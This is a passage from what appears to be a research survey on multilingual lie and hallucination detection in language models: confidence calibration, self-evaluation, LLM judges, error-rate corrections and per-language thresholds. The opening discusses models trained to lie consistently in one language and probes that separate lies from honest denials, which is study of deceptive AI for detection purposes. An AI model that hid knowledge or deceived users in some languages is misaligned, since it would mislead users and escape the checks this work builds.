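The Bengali rule fits the ordinary meaning of lying better, because a model that cannot retrieve a fact in Bengali isn't hiding it from a Bengali user. But the rule has a serious gap, because a model trained to give the same false answer about some topic in Bengali, with or without pressure, would appear to be honestly mistaken. Only a check in another language would reveal that it had the correct answer. The English rule has the opposite weakness with local facts. A model may have learned the name of a village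 official only from Bengali text. It could then lie about the name in Bengali, and an English check would miss the lie because it would find no sign that the model knew the name.

Denials of knowledge make the problem harder because the same words can be a lie or an honest answer. In the Llama answers from Liars' Bench, "I do not know the answer." appears 78 times as a lie and 112 times as an honest answer, so a detector has to measure whether the model knows the answer. Al Zami's team tried to do this by comparing activations for questions the model could answer with those for questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

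The same experiment in Bengali could include questions that the model answers correctly only in English. If the activations for these questions resembled those for known facts, the model would seem to represent the answer as known even when it can't produce it in Bengali. If they resembled those for unknowable facts, that would support treating a Bengali "I do not know" as honest.

A lie-detection test in Bengali should therefore check every fact in both languages and report the results for each row of the table separately. Keeping only the facts known in both languages would avoid the dispute over labels but leave out the questions on which English and Bengali differ most.

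## Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest form of self-evaluation is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, which requires no access to its internals. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared the main versions of the method in seven well-resourced languages. Confidence was best calibrated in English, while its ranking of true and false answers differed less often between languages. In African languages the ranking gets worse too, and rescaling the confidence can't fix that.

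### Four ways to read confidence

Terranova's team gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi to 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. If a model picks option B, its confidence could be the probability of the letter B relative to the other three letters, say 0.70, or the share of ten repeated answers that choose B. When every answer is a single letter, repeated answers can be compared without judging whether they mean the same thing. The researchers also asked the models for a hedge, such as "probably B", and for a percentage.

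To measure a hedge's calibration, researchers first have to convert it to a number. Native speakers rated 560 phrases, and a program then scored each new hedge with a weighted average of the ratings of the most similar phrases. On phrases it had not seen, the program's scores differed from the average human rating by about 7.5 percentage points.

Option probabilities were the best calibrated overall, followed by agreement among ten samples and then hedges. Stated percentages did worst. They clustered on multiples of five, so many answers tied and couldn't be ranked against each other. Confidence from both hedges and percentages sometimes fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing.

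Asking for a hedge also affected the option probabilities. Their expected calibration error was 0.11 when the prompt asked only for a letter and 0.28 when it also asked for a hedge and gave five examples.

### Calibration varies more than ranking

English had a significantly lower calibration error than every other language except French. The paper lists 12 of the 21 language pairs as differing significantly in calibration error. Fewer pairs differ in AUROC. English does better on it than French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese, but not German or Hindi. Higher accuracy explains part of the English lead in calibration, since a model that stays equally confident while making more mistakes becomes overconfident. Language still predicted calibration error after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

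Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern in *MLINGCONF*, which tested token probabilities, P(True) and stated confidence in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai. For GPT-3.5, the average AUROC was between 68 and 71 in all five languages, with Japanese highest. The calibration error ranged from 0.23 in English to 0.41 in Thai. With Llama 3.1, French was about as well calibrated as English.

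In these languages, self-evaluation seems to work less well more because the scores shift than because they fail to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Setting a separate threshold for each language should therefore recover much of the performance that an English threshold would lose.

### Without options to choose from

Most users don't offer a model four options. Terranova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment without the options, using 500 questions per language and five models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured token probability by averaging the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Its calibration error was 0.537, compared with 0.490 for hedges, so hedges were now the better calibrated of the two. The researchers suggest that the average reflects how fluent the wording is more than whether the answer is correct.

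Neither measure was useful for detection, with an AUROC of 55 for token probability and 56 for hedges. Only about a quarter of the answers were correct, but if all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the hedges conveyed an average confidence of about 74%.

This may be partly due to the questions. Some multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following is true for all bases?", make no sense without their options, and the paper doesn't mention removing them. It also didn't test repeated sampling or percentages in this setting, so the full ranking for free-form answers is unknown.

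### How readers understand a hedge

Even a well-calibrated hedge misleads readers who take it to mean a different level of certainty. Terranova and colleagues had ten native speakers of each language rate 80 answers with different degrees of certainty. For each answer, the readers used two sliders to mark the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to express. The average range was 39 to 61% in English, 47 to 69% in Italian and 34 to 60% in Japanese.

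Italian and Hindi readers trusted the weakest expressions more than readers of the other languages, and Japanese readers trusted the strongest ones less. The differences were smallest for moderate expressions. At the second-weakest level, the paper's table places English and German above Italian and Hindi, which contradicts the text. The table probably has the sign reversed, because it also places Italian and Hindi above Japanese but lists no significant difference between English and Japanese.

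The study's design makes the size of these differences hard to judge. GPT-5 mini wrote the expressions separately in each language, so some of the variation may come from the phrases rather than the readers. But the researchers also excluded anyone who rated a low-certainty expression above 60% or a high-certainty one below 40%. That rule removes careless readers, but also people who understand hedges differently. It excluded three of the ten Hindi readers and none of the English readers, so the true differences may be larger.

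Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how readers use expressions of certainty and doubt. They first prompted GPT-4o and two Llama models to add such expressions to their answers in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. GPT-4o's wording followed the habits of each language, with 59% of its expressions weak in Japanese and 80% strong in Mandarin. Its strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English, 18% in Mandarin and 15% on average, compared with about 22% for all its answers, so strong wording was only a modest sign of accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 49% of the strongly worded answers were wrong.

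Bilingual participants then saw difficult trivia questions with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the wording was strong, they relied on the answer about 65% of the time. At that rate, roughly one in ten of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers would be wrong answers that people relied on.

Models hedge more often in Japanese, but the same bilingual people were also more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation, which cancelled out the protection from the extra hedging. This fits with the lower ratings Japanese readers gave in the other study, because a reader can notice that a model sounds unsure and still use its answer. People rely even more on answers with no expression of certainty than on strongly worded ones, and models rarely add such expressions unless prompted.

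### Where the ranking fails

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, covered more low-resource languages. They tested eight families of models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on professionally translated multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. Their low-resource group is Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba. They include English in their high-resource averages, but the next table shows it separately.

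| Languages | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Aya Expanse 8B: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 0.05 | 80 | 57% | 0.21 | 75 |
| Other high-resource | 45% | 0.24 | 66 | 51% | 0.25 | 70 |
| Low-resource | 36% | 0.23 | 61 | 38% | 0.30 | 65 |

Llama's calibration error is about the same in both non-English groups, but its AUROC is lower in the low-resource group. In a separate test of Llama on reading comprehension in 122 language varieties, AUROC also rose with a language's share of web text (rank correlation 0.66).

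Llama was well calibrated in Yoruba, but its confidence was little help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It answered 27% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing, and its average confidence was similarly low, at 29%. Its calibration error of 0.08 was therefore the lowest outside English, but its AUROC was only 58.

The calibration errors should be treated with some caution. Llama's Chinese accuracy was 23.1% and its average confidence was 23.2%, but the reported error is 0.42. Under the usual formula, an error that high would require confidence of about 10% or less on most correct answers, but confidence on those answers averaged 22%. The calculation may have given nearly empty confidence groups as much weight as full ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the odd result to the model's poor Chinese and advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is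 no better than guessing. The AUROC values don't depend on the confidence groups.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages, using 500 professionally translated questions and seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The instructions were always in English. The AUROC for option probabilities fell from 82 in English to 60 in the African languages, and the AUROC for stated confidence fell from 71 to 54. The two methods were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages the calibration error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for option probabilities.

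The models answered only half as many questions correctly in the African languages, so the gap might reflect harder questions rather than less reliable confidence. Confidence, like a probe, may rank answers well by separating easy questions from hard ones, which helps less when nearly all are hard. Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, to match the accuracy in the African languages, and the gap almost disappeared. On the hardest tenth of the questions, the English AUROC was 54.

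That comparison matches the hardest English questions with all the questions in the African languages. Grimbly therefore compared the languages within groups of questions that were equally difficult in English. Between 54 and 91% of the gap remained, depending on how the study measured difficulty and weighted the groups. But within almost every group, the models answered less accurately in the African languages, so the experiment can't show whether their stated confidence is less reliable in Hausa or Yoruba or the same questions are harder for them in those languages.

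Users face the same unreliable warnings under either explanation, but the remedy differs. If difficulty is the cause, models that know more in these languages should also produce more useful confidence scores. Grimbly's results give this some support, since AUROC rose with accuracy along nearly the same curve in English and the African languages. Accuracy did not help predict AUROC in Terranova and colleagues' study, but their analysis compared only well-resourced languages and adjusted for differences between models, which leaves much less variation in accuracy.

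### Does it help to ask in English?

A user who has an answer in Hindi could ask the model in English whether it is correct. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. They used ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. Each model answered a question and then judged that answer six times, with the instruction in a different language each time. The accuracy of the answers therefore stayed fixed, and only the model's confidence in them could change.

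On average, the language of the instruction changed the AUROC by at most 2 points and the calibration error by up to 0.04. English had no special advantage. French instructions gave the lowest calibration error, and Korean or Chinese instructions gave the highest. Writing the instruction in the language requested for the answer raised the AUROC by 2 to 3 points on two of the three question sets, which slightly favors asking in Hindi about a Hindi answer.

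The average differences are small, but confidence in an individual answer can change greatly with the language of the instruction. One correct French answer had a confidence of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. The models had to reply with the English words "True" or "False" whatever the instruction language, because many tokenizers split the translated words into pieces. Self-checks entirely in Hindi may behave differently.

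Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence from a low-resource language, Bengali. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer mathematics problems in Bengali and seven other languages, then asked it in English whether its answers were correct. P(True) had a similar calibration error in all eight languages, between about 0.10 and 0.17. The self-check seems to have responded to the content of the Bengali answers, although the researchers think the English instruction outweighed it. In a related test, the model solved 64% of the problems in English and 18% in Bengali. If accuracy was similar here, its average confidence must have been above 50% in English and below about 35% in Bengali.

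The same method did worse on factual questions, where the error was 0.19 in English and averaged 0.32 in six other languages. Those languages didn't include Bengali, and none of the three studies of P(True) covered an African language.

Grimbly machine-translated the questions in African languages into English before the models answered them, which raised accuracy by 9 percentage points and AUROC by 6 points. When questions were matched for difficulty in English, translation closed about a quarter of the AUROC gap. Translation errors may explain some of the rest.

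English can also be the wrong choice for questions about local knowledge. Xue and colleagues wrote questions about the culture, history and geography of places where their five languages are spoken. Llama 3.1 first identified the language most closely connected with each question and then answered in it. Compared with always using English, this raised accuracy from 78 to 79% and AUROC from 73 to 77. Yeom and colleagues found a larger gain in accuracy on similar questions but no gain in AUROC, which averaged 80 when the question and answer were both in the local language and about the same when both were in another language.

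### Reducing overconfidence during training

Some of the overconfidence comes from instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. For *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three models on data from high-resource languages and tested them in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, tuning raised the model's confidence but did not change its accuracy.

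Label smoothing reduces this effect. Ordinary training rewards a model for moving the probability of the correct token toward 1. Smoothing lowers that target and spreads a small share of the probability over all K possible tokens:

new target = (1 − β) × old target + β ÷ K

With β = 0.1 and four possible tokens, the target would be 0.925 for the correct token and 0.025 for each of the other three. Training then rewards extreme confidence less. The table gives averages over 42 languages for models tuned on the same dataset.

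| Model | Before tuning: accuracy | Calibration error | After tuning: accuracy | Calibration error | With smoothing: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6% | 0.051 | 35.9% | 0.185 | 36.0% | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 0.041 | 39.1% | 0.066 | 39.4% | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% | 0.023 | 44.0% | 0.073 | 44.1% | 0.038 |

Smoothing removes most or all of the added error without lowering accuracy, and it needs no Yoruba training data. Tuning didn't always hurt calibration. On a harder test in 29 languages, Mistral's calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.129 as its accuracy rose. Huang and colleagues don't report AUROC, so smoothing may lower confidence without making false answers easier to pick out. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally improved AUROC but harmed the calibration of option probabilities.

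### Rescaling confidence or reading it from earlier layers

After training, a developer can still rescale the model's confidence using labelled answers in each language. Grimbly did this for the African languages, and the calibration error of option probabilities fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. The AUROC stayed the same because rescaling didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence.

Zhou and colleagues tried to get a better confidence signal from earlier layers. A model normally converts the activations of its last layer into token probabilities. The researchers applied the same conversion to every layer and recorded the probability each one gave to the model's final answer. In English, calibration was best at the last layer. In most other languages it was best a few layers earlier, typically from layer 24 onward in the 32-layer Llama. The probes of Xiao and colleagues also transferred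 less well near the end of the network.

For each language, a method called LACE averages the probabilities from the layers that are better calibrated than the last one. For Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the average calibration error from 0.22 to 0.06 and raised the AUROC from 64 to 73. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the AUROC rose from 65 to 79. Aya's calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.11, but its AUROC stayed at 68.

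The gains in AUROC are the more important result. The paper compares LACE, which adapts to each language, with rescaling methods that apply one correction to all languages. Rescaling the last layer separately in each language might have reduced the calibration error just as much, as it did for Grimbly, but it could not have improved the ranking. So at least in the Llama models, the earlier layers contain information about correctness that the final probabilities lack.

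LACE requires access to the model's layers and labelled answers in each language. The researchers used 1,000 answers per language and found that 500 led to nearly the same choice of layers, while 100 often led to a different one. The method helped less on open factual questions, where it reduced Llama's average calibration error outside English from 0.26 to 0.21, but the error in English rose from 0.16 to 0.18.

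## Judges and classifiers that read the answer

A classifier trained for the purpose, or a general language model given written instructions (called a judge), can check whether a finished answer is true. Both are detectors, but researchers also use their labels to score other detectors, as Alansari and colleagues did with GPT-4o for Arabic answers. A judge that is poor at Bengali will therefore miss hallucinations in Bengali and distort the measured AUROC of every probe tested on its labels.

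### Planted errors in four South African languages

Ralethe and Buys (2026), in *Multi-Hall-SA*, tested judges in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet extract facts that appear in both the English version and the version in one of these languages of South African government texts about public services. Claude then changed one detail in the same way in both languages: a date or period, an organization or person, a number, or a place. For example, a six-month deadline for claiming unemployment insurance became two years. Each language has 1,750 true and 1,750 altered statements. Two speakers of each language checked a sample of 500 pairs, and both accepted about 90% of them.

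Four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters judged whether each statement contained an error, without seeing any source text. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of false statements that the model flags) and precision (the share of flagged statements that are false).

| Model | English | isiXhosa | isiZulu | Sesotho | Sepedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86 | 78 | 75 | 73 | 71 |
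| Aya-101 | 78 | 73 | 70 | 69 | 67 |
| T0++ | 76 | 68 | 64 | 62 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 59 | 55 | 53 | 51 |

According to the paper, the models found up to 23.6% fewer hallucinations in other languages than in English. Half of the statements are false, so flagging every statement would give an F1 of 67. Seven of the 16 scores outside English are lower than that.

Most of the additional mistakes are misses. On average, the models judged 21.7% of the planted errors correctly in English but missed them in the other language, while they accepted 4.7% of the true statements in English but flagged them in the other language. Ralethe and Buys suggest this is because English training text has gone through more fact-checking. But the same pattern would appear if the models were just more reluctant to flag anything in Sepedi, which a new threshold could correct. We can't tell a misplaced threshold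 from a weaker signal using yes-or-no answers alone, but we could if we had the probability of each "yes" and computed an AUROC for each language.

In a second test, the models also received up to five relevant facts from a knowledge base. Ralethe and Buys report that this reduced the gap between languages by 59.4% on average, though by their F1 scores it fell by about half, from 12.6 to 6.4 points. Gemma's gap shrank from 12 points to 4, so much of its difficulty was probably missing knowledge. Llama's shrank only from 18 to 12, perhaps because it also reads these languages poorly. The facts helped most with altered names of organizations and people, where Gemma's average F1 in the four languages rose from 68 to 87, compared with a rise from 83 to 90 for numbers. Ralethe and Buys treat these gains as an upper limit, since a real system would often retrieve the wrong facts or none.

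In tests with planted errors, models sometimes score higher in another language than in English. In *HalluVerse25* (2025), models had to identify the type of error in sentences about well-known people. Phi-4 scored 69% in Arabic, 66% in English and 61% in Turkish.

### Estimating hallucination rates in 30 languages

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, used a classifier to estimate how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. They machine-translated about 30,000 English passages with planted errors into 30 languages and trained Llama 3 8B to mark the hallucinated tokens, with a Wikipedia article as reference. They then ran the classifier on answers from 11 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

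The classifier makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, so a raw count of marked tokens is misleading. The researchers therefore measured its precision and recall in each language. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, all well-resourced, they paid people to mark the errors. For the other 25 languages, they had GPT-4 write answers and insert errors in them. They left out Amharic and Hausa, among others, because even the best commercial models wrote them badly.

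In the five languages that have both kinds of labels, the classifier's average F1 was 83 with GPT-4's labels but 65 with human labels. It had learned from artificial errors like those in the GPT-4-labelled data.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens in Swahili, of which 1,000 are hallucinated. The classifier marks 600 of those and also 180 of the 9,000 sound tokens. It has marked 780 tokens, which suggests a hallucination rate of 7.8% when the true rate is 10%. Its recall is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its precision is 600/780, or 0.77. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues correct the rate as follows:

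estimated rate = marked share × precision ÷ recall = 7.8% × 0.77 ÷ 0.60 = 10%

Without a correction, the bias can go either way. If the classifier had a recall of 0.90 in English and the same false-alarm rate of 2%, it would mark 10.8% of the English tokens, and the model would seem more truthful in Swahili than in English. If the false-alarm rate in Swahili were 8% instead, the classifier would mark 13.2% of the Swahili tokens, and the model would seem less truthful in Swahili than in English.

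This correction works only if precision is measured on text with a share of hallucinations similar to that in the answers being studied. On a test set where 30% of the tokens are hallucinated, the same classifier would have a precision of 0.93, and the formula would give 12% instead of 10%. Test sets with planted errors probably contain more hallucinations than ordinary answers, so the published rates may be too high.

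An older formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, avoids this problem by using the false-alarm rate instead of precision. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges. The marked share is the sum of two parts:

marked share = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

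true rate = (marked share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate) = (7.8% − 2%) ÷ (60% − 2%) = 10%

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If the judge has a recall of 35% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, the correction divides by the difference, 0.1, so a 1-point error in the share of answers the judge marks changes the estimate by 10 points. Judges are most likely to be weak in low-resource languages, where the correction matters most.

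The correction can change a language's estimated hallucination rate a lot. In Hebrew, the classifier had a precision of 83% but a recall of only 33% on GPT-4's planted errors, so the formula multiplies the share of tokens the classifier marked by 2.5. Hebrew's estimated rate of 16.8% is the highest of the 30 languages, but the classifier must have marked only about 7% of the tokens. Sindhi has the lowest estimate, 5.8%, with a multiplier of 1.2. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between a language's hallucination rate and its share of web text, but errors in the multipliers could hide one.

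The researchers defend their use of GPT-4's labels by comparing estimates based on them with estimates based on human labels in the five languages that have both. The two sets of estimates, for three models in each language, had a correlation of 0.83. However, both sets start from the same marked tokens and differ only in the multiplier, so they would correlate fairly well even if the multipliers were rough. In German, using human labels lowered the estimates by a quarter. The human labels were also not fully independent, because the researchers hired only annotators who reached 40% agreement with GPT-4's labels in a trial.

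### From 306 languages to four

A dataset in many languages does not guarantee a working detector in each of them. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) planned to create training data in all 306 languages of Smart's MultiWikiQA, but ran out of resources after using GPT-5-mini to write false answers in 215. They trained classifiers for 30 of these languages, all European, and published accuracy figures only for Danish and German, where the classifiers labelled about 90% of tokens correctly. They reported hallucination rates for English, German, Danish and Icelandic.

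The classifiers flagged at least one token as hallucinated in 3% of the English answers from a 70-billion-parameter Cogito model and in 19% of its Icelandic answers. These rates are not corrected for classifier errors, and the paper doesn't give the Icelandic classifier's accuracy. If that classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of sound answers, that alone could explain the difference. Such a rate is plausible because a single wrongly marked token is enough to flag an answer. A classifier that wrongly marks 2% of tokens, independently of each other, flags 10% of sound five-token answers and 18% of sound ten-token answers. Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms and finer tokenization may inflate the rates in lower-resource languages.

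Comparisons between models within Icelandic are safer because the same classifier scored them all. It flagged 60% of the answers from the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), so that model probably hallucinates more than the largest.

### Do judges reach the same verdict in every language?

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five language models the same material in different languages, 25 in all, and compared their verdicts. The tasks included mathematics, translation, summarization and answering questions about a passage. The models judged only reference answers, so "correct" was always the right verdict.

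They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means the judge reaches the same verdict in every language, and 0 means its verdicts agree no more often than they would by chance. Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values in their main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

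These kappa values look worse than they are, because kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all verdicts are the same. On questions about a passage, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers, but its kappa was only 0.14. Its verdicts in two languages matched about 96.1% of the time, when chance alone would produce 95.5% at that acceptance rate, so its few mistakes mostly fell on different questions in different languages. Other results are clearly worrying. Llama 3.3 70B accepted only 54% of the correct translations, and on mathematics one judge's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002.

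Consistency was lowest in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its consistency on questions about a passage, from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.32. A majority vote of three open models was usually more consistent than the worst of the three, but for yes-or-no verdicts it beat the best model on only two of the five tasks.

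The judges saw only correct answers, so the experiment can't show how often they accept false ones. Measuring that requires people to label a mixture of true and false answers.

### Judges compared with people

Studies often don't check judges against human ratings or reference labels in the languages where such checks are most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use judges outside English or in several languages. Of these, 23 checked the judge against people or reference labels in at least one language, but some did so only in English. One paper, for example, used a judge on dialogue in five languages but compared its verdicts with human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such check, and three of them used judges in low-resource languages.

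The review also summarizes PARIKSHA, which compared GPT-4 with human raters in ten Indian languages. When they chose the better of two answers, their average kappa was 0.49, with very low agreement in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. When they scored single answers, which is closer to labelling an answer true or false, it was 0.31, with the weakest agreement in Bengali and Odia. GPT-4 and the human raters still ranked the tested models in a similar order, so a judge can be good enough to compare models while making many mistakes on individual answers.

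*Truth Knows No Language* provides the best evidence for judges. People labelled 400 answers per language as truthful or not, and the researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the verdicts of several trained judges matched those labels.

| Judge and training data | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, English only | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
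| Gemma 2 9B, English only | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B, with translations | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The best judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and machine-translated training data was enough to raise its kappa in Basque from 0.48 to 0.60. In English, the Llama judge in the first row does nearly as well as the best judge, but it is almost useless in Basque, so testing only in English can be misleading.

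These judges had an easier task than most. They were trained on labelled answers to TruthfulQA questions, so their training data probably included correct and incorrect answers to the test questions. All five languages also use the Latin script, and even Basque has far more text online than Sepedi.

Newer judges may be better. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 labelled whether models had refused a request, and native speakers almost always agreed with its labels in four of five Indian languages. In Telugu, the reviewer rejected 68 of 320 labels. In all 68 cases, Gemma had labelled as a refusal what the reviewer considered compliance, so the errors would have inflated the refusal rate. Recognizing a refusal is also easier than checking a fact. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, found that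 the better a model is at a language in general, the better it judges whether a text in that language is faithful to its source. If so, judges should improve as models learn more Telugu or Sepedi, but they will remain weakest in the languages where the models they judge are also weakest.

### How a weak judge makes a sound detector look worse

Suppose a judge labels the answers used to test a probe. Some answers it labels false are really true; call their share α. Some it labels true are really false; call their share β. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes mislabelled groups as mixtures of this kind, and the effect on AUROC follows directly. If both labels are right in a pair that AUROC compares, the probe ranks the pair as well as it really can. If one label is wrong, both answers are of the same kind, and the ranking is a coin toss. If both are wrong, a good ranking counts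 as a bad one. Adding up the cases gives

measured AUROC − 50 = (1 − α − β) × (real AUROC − 50)

The next table applies this to a probe with a real AUROC of 85 in every case. The error rate is both the share of true answers the judge rejects and the share of false answers it accepts.

| Constructed case | True answers | False answers | Judge's error rate | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 500 | 500 | 5% | 81.5 |
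| Amharic, weaker judge | 500 | 500 | 20% | 71 |
| Amharic, same judge quality, few true answers | 100 | 900 | 5% | 74 |
| Amharic, weaker judge, few true answers | 100 | 900 | 20% | 60 |

In the last row, the judge correctly accepts 80 true answers but also accepts 180 false ones, so most of the answers it labels true are false. The measured AUROC falls from 81.5 in English to 60 in Amharic, and a researcher might conclude that the signal is nearly absent in Amharic, although the probe works equally well in both languages. The third row shows that the AUROC can fall even when the judge is equally good in both languages. If the model is usually wrong in Amharic, there are few true answers to accept, so the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the answers labelled true.

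Labelling mistakes distort comparisons between detectors within one language less than comparisons across languages. If the mistakes are random, α and β are the same for every detector tested on the same answers, so the detectors' measured scores move closer to 50 but keep their order. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) uses the same property to train classifiers on noisy labels. So even with a poor judge, a finding that probes beat repeated sampling in Bengali can still hold, but a finding that probes work better in English than in Bengali may not.

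If a judge's mistakes and a detector's scores share a cause, such as the length of the answer, the detector's measured AUROC can be too high. *The Illusion of Progress* scored the same English detectors twice, first with labels based on word overlap and then with a language model's verdicts, which matched human judgment more closely. For Mistral on one set of questions, the AUROC of a detector based on token probabilities fell by 45.9% when the model's verdicts replaced the word-overlap labels.

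Where the mistakes are random, a modest number of human labels can correct the score. In the second row of the table, α and β are both 0.2. If Amharic speakers checked 100 answers the judge had labelled true and 100 it had labelled false, they could estimate α and β with a standard error of about 4 points each. Dividing the measured 21 points above guessing by the estimated factor of 0.6 recovers the real 35, with a standard error of about 3 points from the estimates of α and β. In the last row the factor is only 0.28, so the same 200 checks would give a standard error of about 6 points.

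## What uneven detection does to a safety guarantee

Users see only the answers the detector did not flag. How many of those are wrong depends on the model's accuracy as well as the detector, as with the Capitals questions.

### What users receive

Suppose a company withholds every answer that its detector flags. In English, 10% of the model's answers are wrong, and the detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 English answers, users receive 20 wrong ones and 855 correct ones, so about 2.3% of the answers they receive are wrong.

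In a second language, half of the model's answers are wrong and every detector score is lower by 1, as in the earlier example of a shift. The English threshold then flags 44% of the wrong answers and 0.4% of the true ones. Of 1,000 answers, users receive 280 wrong ones and 498 true ones, so 36% of the answers they receive are wrong.

If 95% of the requests are in English, about 3.8% of all delivered answers are wrong. A company that tracks only this combined figure would not notice the problem. If the share of English requests falls to 80%, the figure rises to 8.4%, even if the model and the detector stay the same.

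The next table adds two other thresholds for the second language, using the same bell curves as before.

| Constructed case | Wrong answers caught | True answers flagged | All answers withheld | Wrong among delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| Second language, English threshold | 44% | 0.4% | 22% | 36% |
| Second language, threshold set to flag 5% of true answers | 80% | 5% | 42.5% | 17% |
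| Second language, threshold set to match English delivered errors | 98.5% | 38% | 68% | 2.3% |

Resetting the threshold makes the detector as good as it is in English, but 17% of the answers users receive are still wrong. To bring that down to 2.3%, the company has to withhold two thirds of all answers, including many correct ones. A detector can therefore work equally well in both languages without making users equally safe, and a company should say which of the two it is claiming.

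### Guarantees on average and guarantees for each language

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that keeps a system to a chosen error rate, however accurate the underlying model is. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) applied it to simple classifiers that sort news articles by topic and tweets by sentiment, mostly in African languages. For each new article, the method produces a set of topics that should include the correct one at least 90% of the time. If the set contains exactly one topic, the system assigns it. Otherwise, a person decides.

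Setting the threshold takes n labelled articles. Each gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct topic. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the accepted error rate. With 99 articles and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set for a new article contains every topic with a probability of at least 0.3.

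The set leaves out the correct topic only if the new article's score is higher than the 90th smallest of the 99. The method assumes that the new article is exchangeable with the labelled ones, so any of the 100 articles could equally well have been the new one. The new article's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the ten highest at most 10% of the time.

If the labelled articles come from many languages, the guarantee holds only on average across those languages. The set could be wrong every time in a language with 5% of the traffic and still be right 90% of the time overall, if it were right 94.7% of the time in the other languages.

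Vangala and Navya found a milder version of this. With one threshold for 16 languages, the sets contained the correct topic for 90.2% of news articles overall, but for 77.5% in Somali and 96.4% in Nigerian Pidgin. When they set a separate threshold for each language, without retraining the classifier, every language came within about a percentage point of 90%. In Somali, accuracy on the articles the system labelled by itself rose from 79.5% to 94.4%, but the share of articles sent to a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%.

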